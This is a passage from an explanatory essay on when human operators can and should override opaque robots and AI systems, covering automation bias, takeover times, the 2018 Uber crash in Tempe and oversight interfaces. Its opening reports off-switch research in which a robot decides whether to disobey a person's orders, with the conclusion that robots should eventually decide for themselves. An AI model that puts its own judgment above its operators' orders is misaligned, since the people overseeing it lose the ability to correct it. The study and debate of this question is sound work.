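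The game assumes that the person knows the value of the action. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) keeps this assumption but stresses that the robot can't always trust the person to be rational. The operator of an opaque robot may be rational and still not know whether her car is braking for a child or a plastic bag. Opacity raises her error rate and so weakens the robot's reason to defer to her. On the other hand, she may know a fact that the robot lacks, such as the broken leg. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that without such a fact, even a robot that knew exactly what a person wanted could choose something disastrous.

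In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider orders in general. Their robot infers what a person wants from her orders, then decides whether to follow the latest one. They prove that if she sometimes gives the wrong order, a robot with an accurate model of her does better on average than one that always obeys. As the robot learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for her.

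This result depends on the robot's model being accurate. In simulations, robots whose models left out things that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if they had obeyed. For example, if an operator says "go slower" to keep the noise down during a speech, a robot that considers only speed and breakages would treat the order as a mistake. Adding irrelevant things to the model did less harm and made the robots more obedient.

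As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey the first ten orders and check whether its model can explain each one separately. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

Most of the learned controllers described earlier don't work out whether to defer to anyone, so these models are more useful as advice to designers than as predictions about current robots. They also show a gap in the argument from track records, because an operator can have good reason to override a robot that is more accurate than she is if what it does accurately isn't what she wants. A robot may have an excellent record of not breaking glasses, but if nobody recorded the noise it made, that record is no reason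 to let it make noise during the speech.

### Practical judgement and intuition

Nathan Wood and Andrew Rebera argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (July 2026) that experienced people of good character can see what matters in a situation without applying rules, and that no formula captures this kind of judgement. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss that he is bathing, which might make a human soldier hold fire. Most of their examples are military, and they support their case with argument, not experiments.

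Wood and Rebera add that people can also apply this judgement to the system itself. An operator can get to know a robot much as a handler gets to know an animal, and learn from subtle cues what it is about to do and when it is near its limits. This is their most useful suggestion for deciding when to override, because operators can use it to discover the kinds of case the robot handles badly.

Engineers can test whether an operator's hunches about a robot arm are reliable, though Millar and Kerr would presumably call it luck if she stopped the arm on a hunch and turned out to be right. She could press a key whenever she expects the arm to fail, and the engineers could compare the times with what happened next. If she stopped the arm, they would have to replay the scene in a simulator to find out whether it would have failed. If her hunches proved more reliable than the robot in some kind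 of case, they would be good evidence in such cases.

Wood and Rebera are less convincing when they argue that machines can't have this sensitivity. They reason that if people could write it down as rules, someone would probably have programmed it already. But learned controllers acquire abilities that nobody has written down, such as folding a t-shirt on an unfamiliar robot, so a machine may be able to learn a skill that people can't state as rules. An operator's familiarity with a robot may also be short-lived. If the manufacturer retrains the controller overnight, the robot may behave differently in the morning, and some of the cues the operator has learned may mislead her.

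Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up. By default, they would not use an opaque system unless it clearly improves results or reduces the work needed, and they advise a commander to consider one when she would otherwise run out of judgement for the decisions ahead. Like Millar and Kerr, they would let a robot work if it clearly does better. The main difference is that Wood and Rebera want people to use their judgement before the robot starts, when there is still time to think about which tasks to give it and under what limits.

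Wood and Rebera consider the objection that some people lack the judgement to recognize their own limits, and answer that a superior should then take the decision away from them. To the objection that people who delegate to machines lose their skills, they reply that people should delegate only when they must. If a person's judgement starts the day at 100 and runs down towards 0, someone who has delegated tasks should end the day near 0, and if she has more left, she delegated too much. This would be bad advice for a robot's operator, because she needs enough judgement left to stop the arm if it reaches for a child's hand in the last minute of her shift.

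## How well people judge machine decisions

An operator who overrides a robot only in the kinds of cases where she is more accurate needs to know roughly how accurate she and the robot are, and which kind of case she is facing. People often get at least one of these wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it, or to miss what the machine does not report. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's decisions even when they are better than the alternative.

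Most of the evidence on opaque decisions and human override comes from decision software. In the robot experiments described here, people follow a robot or take its advice, but none of the experiments includes a stop button.

### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot they had just watched fail. The 42 volunteers were mostly students, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led them to a conference room, but for some it first went into the wrong room and drove round in a circle twice. Once the volunteers were in the conference room, the researchers closed the door and filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers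 opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked doorway they had entered through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. In exploratory variations with other volunteers, some followed the robot even though an experimenter had told them it had broken down. When it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

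This striking result doesn't show that all 26 people made a mistake. There was smoke in the corridor they knew, and the robot offered a way round it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016) reports other explanations that the researchers considered. Participants may have realized that they weren't in danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The group was also small. Even if a fifth of people would refuse to follow a robot they had seen fail, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 13 participants who had seen it fail would refuse. The dark room is better evidence of misplaced trust, because the robot's advice looked bad there, but fewer people faced that situation.

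A hidden researcher was steering the robot, so it had no learned controller. The experiment therefore tests what people believe about robots, regardless of how the robots are controlled. These participants seem to have believed the words written on the robot's side.

People lost trust in a robot guide much more readily in a computer simulation. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two experiments, with 106 and 129 people recruited online. Participants had to find their way out of a virtual office building and could choose to have a robot guide them. The robot either went straight to the exit, wandered for 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit. Participants then chose whether to use the robot in a second building. The number who said they trusted it was 53% lower when it had performed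 badly, and people's stated trust closely matched their decision to use it.

In pilot tests, the researchers had tried several other kinds of failure and dropped them because participants took too long to notice that anything was wrong. One robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept driving into a wall close to the exit, and participants didn't realize it was stuck. Some of what looks like excessive trust may therefore be a failure to notice the robot's mistakes.

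*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* reports a later virtual evacuation in which some participants also saw a crowd running the other way. In one version, a robot led the participant all the way to the exit. In the other, stationary robots pointed the participant from one to the next. The percentages show how many people followed:

| What the participant had seen | One robot leads | Several robots point |
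|---|---|---|
| No mistake and no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| The robot making a mistake | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both | under 12% | 3% |

The crowd deterred people more than the robot's own mistake did. For an operator, a report from a separate sensor or a colleague that contradicts the robot might be the equivalent of the crowd.

It isn't clear why people forgave the robot in the staged fire but not in the simulations. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a feeling of real danger may increase trust, perhaps because people in danger are glad to hand over responsibility. But participants in the maze also had a calm moment to decide whether they wanted the robot's help, while those in the fire opened a door and found it already pointing. An operator's situation is closer to the fire, since her robot is usually moving before she has formed an opinion.

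### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people form their own judgement, which they could then defend. Participants acted as someone deciding on drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

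After the participant had answered and rated their confidence, a robot gave its opinion. It agreed in half of the rounds and disagreed in the rest, regardless of who was right. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and said that the decision was up to the participant. Nobody learned during the task whether any answer was correct.

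The first experiment involved 135 students, who met either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. The second involved 423 people online in the United States:

| | Students | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot had disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. This is possible because a robot that disagrees with people regardless of the truth is right only when they are wrong, which happened about 35% of the time with these participants.

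The robot's appearance made little difference. The students reversed their answers about as often for the projection as for the physical robot. Online, people reversed 65.1% of the time when a plain machine with cameras displayed its opinion as text, compared with 67.9% for the animated humanoid. Operators probably can't count on being more sceptical of a robot arm than of a humanoid.

It seems harsh to think, as Holbrook and colleagues do, that people might have been expected to notice that the robot was unreliable. If the robot had been as accurate as the students and its errors independent of theirs, it would have disagreed with them in about five rounds out of 12. It disagreed in six, which is too small a difference to arouse suspicion. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task above their own. Anyone who sincerely believed that had good reason to switch, but it was a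 mistake to believe it without any track record.

Participants did use some judgement. They were less likely to reverse a correct answer, and those who kept their answers had initially been more confident than those who changed them (about 66% compared with 49% among the students). Participants were also more reluctant to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues emphasize that the task wasn't particularly stressful and does not resemble real military targeting, and that future studies should include soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff.

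Other experiments have found less deference. In *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, participants chose between a visible toy brick, which they knew had the highest possible value, and a hidden one that a robot indicated. They picked the hidden one about 30% of the time, possibly out of kindness to the robot. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* found that people obeyed a human coach more than a robot coach when asked to continue a task they wanted to stop, though most obeyed the robot too. Military cadets obeyed the robot no more than civilians did.

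The subject of the advice may also matter. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. But unlike Holbrook and colleagues, who counted what people did, this study relied on people's own written accounts, and hardly anyone describes themselves as following blindly.

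### Abandoning software that makes mistakes

People sometimes make the opposite mistake with forecasting software. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 participants in total. In the first, participants played university admissions officers and used facts such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

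Some participants first saw 15 results for the model, for themselves, or for both, while others saw none. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, earning one dollar for each prediction that came close enough. The model was more accurate than people in all five studies, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human.

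Dietvorst and colleagues explain this by saying that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. A driver shrugs off picking a slow route to work herself, but she may stop using her car's navigation system if it picks the same route.

This study resembles the maze experiment more than the fire. In both, people had time to choose and the obvious alternative of relying on themselves. It differs from an override, though, because participants had to accept or reject the model for all ten students at once. Someone who noticed that the model did badly with one type of student couldn't reject it for those students alone. A robot's operator can make the same all-or-nothing choice by turning it off for the day after it drops a glass, but can also take over only for wet glasses.

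In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A robot's developers could apply this by letting operators adjust its speed or choose the order of its tasks. But making these small adjustments could lead operators to feel in control of decisions they can't affect.

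### Woods's case against robophobia

The roboticist Noel Sharkey told Scientific American that "people need to trust machines less", The Christian Science Monitor reports. Woods thinks scholars have neglected the opposite danger, a bias against machines that make decisions, which he calls robophobia. He thinks the right question is whether a machine outperforms the current method, not whether it has flaws.

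Woods draws examples from many fields. Patients prefer a human diagnosis even when told that the computer is more accurate. In a 2018 survey of more than 2,000 patients, only 36% would have agreed to robot-assisted surgery, which Woods describes as safer than traditional surgery. Arizona's governor ended Uber's self-driving tests in the state after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, but changed nothing in response to the roughly 1,000 people killed in crashes involving human drivers that year.

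Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. Americans drive close to 90 million miles for every road death, and Uber's test cars had driven only a few million miles in total, so one death was no evidence that they were safer than people. Woods also cites Tesla's figure of one crash per 3.34 million miles with its driver assistance on, against one per 492,000 miles for US drivers generally. But drivers had to supervise the system and mostly used it on motorways, where crashes are rarer, so Tesla's figure measures the combined safety of car and driver, mostly on easier roads.

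The Uber crash involved both kinds of error. Woods points out that a test driver was behind the wheel and failed to intervene. Robophobia may have influenced the governor's decision, but it did not make the driver more watchful. People who decide whether to allow a machine may be too suspicious of it, while those who supervise it every day become too trusting. Woods acknowledges that people sometimes rely too much on machines they initially distrusted. His strongest evidence concerns whether to adopt machines, and is less useful for deciding when an operator should override one.

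MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies, covering more than 82,000 reactions. The analysis found that people preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than humans and didn't feel that the task called for personal treatment. They welcomed it for detecting fraud, for example, but not for therapy or job interviews. The preference for AI was stronger with physical robots than with software. If that is right, studies of software may overstate how much an operator will distrust a robot arm, whose work is rarely personal.

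*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. On average, participants were slightly averse to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The paper argues that this resistance is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. Both reviews measured how people felt about AI or which option they preferred, so neither shows whether people reject the right decisions.

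### Overrides in courts and child welfare

Researchers usually can't tell whether people override the right decisions, because they can't see what would have happened without the override. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge detains him instead. The override was a mistake if he would have returned to court, but his detention prevents anyone from finding out. When the judge releases defendants the algorithm would have detained, researchers can see whether they return, but these are only the defendants the judge considered safe. Their return rate therefore doesn't show how accurate the algorithm would have been about those the judge detained.

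Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated the missing outcomes by comparing bail judges. Courts assign cases to these judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Outcomes for defendants whom lenient judges release therefore give some idea of what would have happened to similar defendants whom strict judges detain.

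"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion", a study of bail decisions, estimates that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to recent dramatic events. Banning overrides would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the few who know when to overrule the algorithm.

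*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, reports better judgment among child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. A program shows them a risk score for each case. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they were still less likely to follow wrong scores than correct ones, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

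This is encouraging because the errors were real, not planted. The staff could also consult the caller's account and the family's records, so they had grounds for doubting a score without understanding how the program had calculated it. But "wrong" here means that the score differed from what the program should have shown, so the study can't establish how often the staff's final decision was the best one for the child.

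Stopping a robot also hides what it would have done. If an operator halts an arm before it reaches a glass, nobody sees whether it would have knocked the glass over. She sees the accidents she fails to prevent but not which stops were needless, so she may learn to stop the robot too often. If the robot almost always succeeds, she may instead learn that watching it is a waste of time.

### People and AI together

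*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing.

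Which partner was stronger made a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both. Where the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own. Two of the experiments show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

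If the errors were independent, the people classifying birds must have reached the right answer in about 86% of the cases where they and the AI would have disagreed. For the hotel reviews, the figure is only about 60%, while always accepting the AI's answer would have given 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If they are right, people may have trouble supervising a machine that is much better than they are at the same task.

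The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since improved greatly. Decision software now probably outperforms the person overseeing it more often than not, as it did with the hotel reviews but not with the birds. Many robots are still worse than their supervisors. For example, a robot that fails at nearly half of its household chores is much worse at them than the person supervising it. A self-driving car on a quiet motorway may already drive better than its supervisor.

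The average also gives every error equal weight. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work: people take over when the system fails, they detect its errors, or they and the system together do better than either would alone. Vaccaro and colleagues tested for the third. A robot's operator could reduce the number of tasks completed correctly and still be worth having if her needless stops waste only a few seconds each and her useful ones prevent injuries. Someone classifying a hotel review has no option like stopping, which does little harm when it is unnecessary.

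Even experts are subject to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. All groups were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

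*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For one group, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73%, while the other group scored 85%. The trial was small and had no group that worked without advice, but it suggests that a training course alone won't protect an operator from errors in a machine's advice.

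### When overrides improve results

The software studies suggest that overrides are more likely to help when the person is good at the task and knows something the machine doesn't. The child welfare staff had the caller's account, and the better judges used information that the algorithm lacked. Among the robot experiments, the virtual evacuation best fits this pattern, because people were much less willing to follow the robot when they saw a crowd running the other way. An operator who watches only through the robot's own camera is less likely to make a good override than one in the room.

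People also need to find out how often the machine is right. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes experiments in which people inspected items from a production line with an automatic aid. After each decision they learned whether the item was faulty, so they could judge their own performance and the aid's. Studies of this kind show that people trust a machine more when it is more accurate. Holbrook's participants had no such feedback and assumed that the robot was good.

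Holbrook's participants made up their own minds before seeing the robot's answer, as is commonly suggested, but still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues mention two stronger measures, requiring people to deliberate for a period before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures like these reduced excessive trust. Neither is much use to someone watching a robot arm, because the arm's movement reveals its decision. That person could apply them to decisions made in advance, such as whether the robot should carry wine glasses.

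Because the judges differed so much, it would also make sense to measure operators individually. An employer might let everyone stop the robot but allow only those with a good record to steer it. That requires data on what happens when people intervene, which the robot experiments described here don't provide. They recorded whether people followed a robot or changed their answers to match its advice. The evidence about the quality of overrides comes from studies of software.

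Engineers could get such data by using random assignment, as the courts do. In a test with plastic glasses and nobody within the arm's reach, they could disable the stop button in a random tenth of cases and count how often the arm would have broken something.

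## Whether there is time and means to take over

An operator may be right that her robot is making a mistake and still be unable to correct it, because the robot acts too fast or because none of her controls would help. Before an intervention takes effect, she has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it, and then the robot has to respond.

### Five seconds on a motorway

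Suppose a car with a learned controller is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h). A lorry has broken down in its lane 150 metres ahead, and the car isn't slowing down. It will reach the lorry in five seconds. The driver's times below are illustrative, and the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared:

| Stage | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| The driver notices the lorry | 1 s | 30 m |
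| She understands that it is stationary and the car isn't braking | 1 s | 30 m |
| She decides to brake instead of steering round it | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| She moves her foot to the pedal and presses it | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| The car brakes to a halt | 3.75 s | 56 m |

The car stops four metres short of the lorry. The driver had only about three of the five seconds to react, because the car needed the remaining distance to stop.

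Opacity can lengthen the second stage. The driver doesn't know whether the controller has detected the lorry and is about to brake. If she waits one more second to find out, she will hit the lorry at about 74 km/h.

### Touching the controls and driving well

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, which would be just quick enough to avoid the lorry. But averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 seconds, when people only had to brake at a bright red stop sign, to 19.79 seconds, when they had a 60-second countdown.

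Drivers generally took longer to take over when they had more time to do it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they use the extra time to check their mirrors and settle into position. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds on average, enough for the car in the example to travel another 40 metres. Drivers were about one second faster the second time they had to take over.

These figures measure the time until a driver first acts, not until she has the car under control. Several of the experiments measured the time until the driver had turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver who swerves into the next lane without looking may therefore record a faster time than one who checks it first. In later simulator research, quicker takeovers were associated with harder braking, sharper steering and moderately more crashes. The speed may not have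 caused the crashes, since emergencies make people react quickly and are also more dangerous.

An operator on a real road may well be slower than the reported average. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car, and the averages left out people who never reacted. All but 34 of the 520 test conditions also included an alert. A robot that hasn't detected its own mistake gives no alert, so its operator has to notice the problem unaided.

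Zhang and colleagues caution that their results can't establish how much warning is safe, because accidents depend on the slowest reactions. One earlier review they summarize considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered ten seconds adequate. Rules can require that much warning before the car hands control back to the driver, but only for problems that the car detects in advance.

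### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation can make an operator's job harder. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators had once controlled the process by hand. Engineers automated whatever they could and left operators with the rest, including any emergency the engineers hadn't foreseen. Operators therefore got the hardest cases, but had lost the daily practice that would have prepared them. Between emergencies they had to watch for rare faults, although people can't stay alert for long when almost nothing happens.

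Making a robot more reliable gives its operator less practice at taking over. If a robot needs help once in 200 hours, an operator who works 40 hours a week takes over about every five weeks. If engineers make it ten times as reliable, she takes over about once a year. She faces far fewer emergencies but is less prepared for each one. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practice in a simulator.

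Jones (2015) argues in *The Ironies of Automation Law* that lawmakers have repeated the engineers' mistake. When automation causes a problem, they simply add a person to the process or remove one, which can leave people less protected than before.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed her. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car.

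The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path or response |
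|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
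| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It then predicted her path from how objects of the new type usually move. A bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, normally travels along the lane. The designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

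Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision would take very hard braking. The company was worried about false alarms and wanted to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. But the car did not alert her when this second began. If it could no longer avoid the collision after that second, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

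The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because the car's radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes couldn't prioritize commands from one system over the other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. For 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

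The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. To stop in time, the operator would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of coming out of a bend. The average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' most urgent test conditions was 2.25 seconds, so even an attentive operator might not have stopped in time. But Uber's operators were supposed to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, which would have saved time. Slowing down or steering might also have been enough to avoid hitting Herzberg.

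Uber had made inattention more likely and harder to detect. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one and given the remaining operator a tablet for noting unusual events. A camera recorded the operator, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in a system that rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

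The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. According to Fortune (2019), a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in March 2019 but asked the police to investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR reported in *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

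### How much of this was opacity

Most of the failures in Tempe involved design and supervision choices that people could understand without interpreting a neural network. Engineers could state the rules for discarding an object's history and suppressing the brakes in a sentence each, and they changed both after the crash. Putting a second person in the car or checking the recordings didn't require understanding the software's learned parameters either. The classifications may be an exception. The NTSB shows when they changed but doesn't explain why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, and if a learned model was responsible, perhaps nobody could explain it.

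The designers could also have made the system less opaque to the operator. Her tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but the car did not warn her that it was holding back the brakes. A warning 1.2 seconds before the impact would probably have come too late. An earlier alert that the software kept changing how it classified the object ahead might have made her look up, though she might have learned to ignore such alerts if they were frequent.

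An attentive operator would have seen a person in the road and known that the car should slow down, however the software had classified her. It would have been harder to tell whether the car was about to slow down. The car was covering 20 metres every second, so waiting to find out would have left less room to stop. Yet Uber expected operators to intervene in emergencies only when a collision was imminent, which gave them a reason to wait.

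Programmed rules can leave an operator as badly placed to intervene as a learned controller can. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had used programmed criteria to classify the jet as a missile homing in on its radar. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Unlike in Tempe, the operators were paying attention, but they lacked the information to see that the classification was wrong. Less than two weeks later, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy jet.

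### Safe and unsafe stops

An operator who doesn't have time to work out a better action may still have time to press a stop button. Whether that helps depends on what the robot does next. A warehouse robot moving at walking pace can usually brake within a metre or so and stand still until someone checks it. Even for this robot, designers must choose between cutting the power and keeping it on to hold the robot still. If a gripper needs power to keep its fingers closed, cutting the power will make it drop whatever it is holding.

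A drone's stop button should make it hover, fly home or land, because if its motors stopped 50 metres up, it would hit the ground in just over three seconds. Hovering gives the operator time to think, but only until the battery runs down, and landing isn't safe over a lake or a crowd.

In most robotic surgery today, a surgeon steers the instruments, so there is no machine decision to override. If a learned controller were making the cut, freezing the blade could be dangerous because the patient's tissue would keep moving with every breath. Withdrawing the blade could also cause harm if it were pressing on a bleeding vessel. A surgeon would need a way to take over the instrument from its current position and enough practice to finish the operation herself.

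The harm done by a needless stop therefore depends partly on design. It was small in the case of the wine glass, which made stopping the arm such an easy choice. Engineers have to work out a safe response for each stage of a task before the robot starts, since the operator won't have time to invent one.

### Supervising many robots from a distance

Companies can save money by having one person supervise many robots. Suppose each robot needs two minutes of help every hour. Ten robots would keep their supervisor busy for 20 minutes of each hour, so if the calls came at random, about a third of them would come while she was helping another robot. Most warehouse robots can wait safely for help, but a delay would be dangerous for a car about to hit a lorry.

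Calls for help may also come all at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. The robotaxi company Waymo said its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but that they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. So many cars asked at once that the staff were slow to answer, which added to the congestion.

Remote supervision adds a further delay. If video takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator and her command takes as long to get back, she loses half a second even if she reacts instantly. In the motorway example, this would turn a stop four metres short of the lorry into a collision at about 48 km/h. A robot arm moving at half a metre a second travels 25 centimetres in that time, which is enough to knock over a glass.

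Waymo reduces the problem by having its remote staff, some of them in the Philippines, advise the cars instead of driving them. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, described this arrangement to a US Senate committee in February 2026. If a car's software cannot determine whether a road is closed, for example, it can send camera images to a staff member, who may say whether the road is closed or suggest a route. The software still steers and brakes, so it can react to a child running into the road without waiting for a reply.

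This arrangement works best when the car detects that it needs help. If the car misclassifies a pedestrian and predicts her path with high confidence, nothing prompts it to request help, and a remote adviser who is helping another car won't notice the error. Remote advice can get a stuck car moving again, but it can't replace a person who can brake.

### What overseers need from an interface

Even an operator with enough time and a safe stop may do badly if her screen encourages her to do the wrong job. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists in total. Participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 answers to test questions, then designed an interface for the task on paper.

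Most of the graders started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. With less than 15 seconds per answer, they found this frustrating and unworkable. They concluded it would be better to concentrate on the cases that mattered most, such as students who might fail because of a grading mistake.

Faas and colleagues identified four needs:

- Overseers need to know what their role is and what they are responsible for.
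- They need to understand what the AI system does well or badly and how it reaches its decisions.
- They want to make a meaningful contribution.
- They want contact with other overseers, and some also want to interact with the system as if it were a colleague.

The participants' designs reflect these needs. Two groups left out the button for accepting each grade, because it would tempt people to regrade everything. Others added confidence scores or reminders to take breaks. One group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other tutors, and another added a penguin that danced when a student had answered well.

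The study involved few people, and nobody tested whether the new interfaces would help them catch more errors. Someone overseeing grading can also set a difficult case aside and return to it later, which a robot's operator usually can't do. But the operator probably does need a clear role too. In Tempe, Uber wanted one person to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road. A robot's developers could let the operator mark an event with a single button and describe it after the robot has stopped.

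Confidence scores are harder to transfer, because they may draw an operator's attention away from a robot that is confidently wrong, as KataGo was. Faas and colleagues warn that a humanlike AI colleague might increase bias. An operator might find a robot arm with a friendly penguin on its screen more pleasant to supervise, but might also be slower to press the stop button.

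## What the law requires human overseers to be able to do

Uber decided for itself how many people to put in its test cars and how much information the software would give them. Lawmakers have since written more detailed rules for such choices. Some require manufacturers to build machines that a person can supervise, and others excuse the person from supervising.

### Article 14 and a robot that stitches wounds

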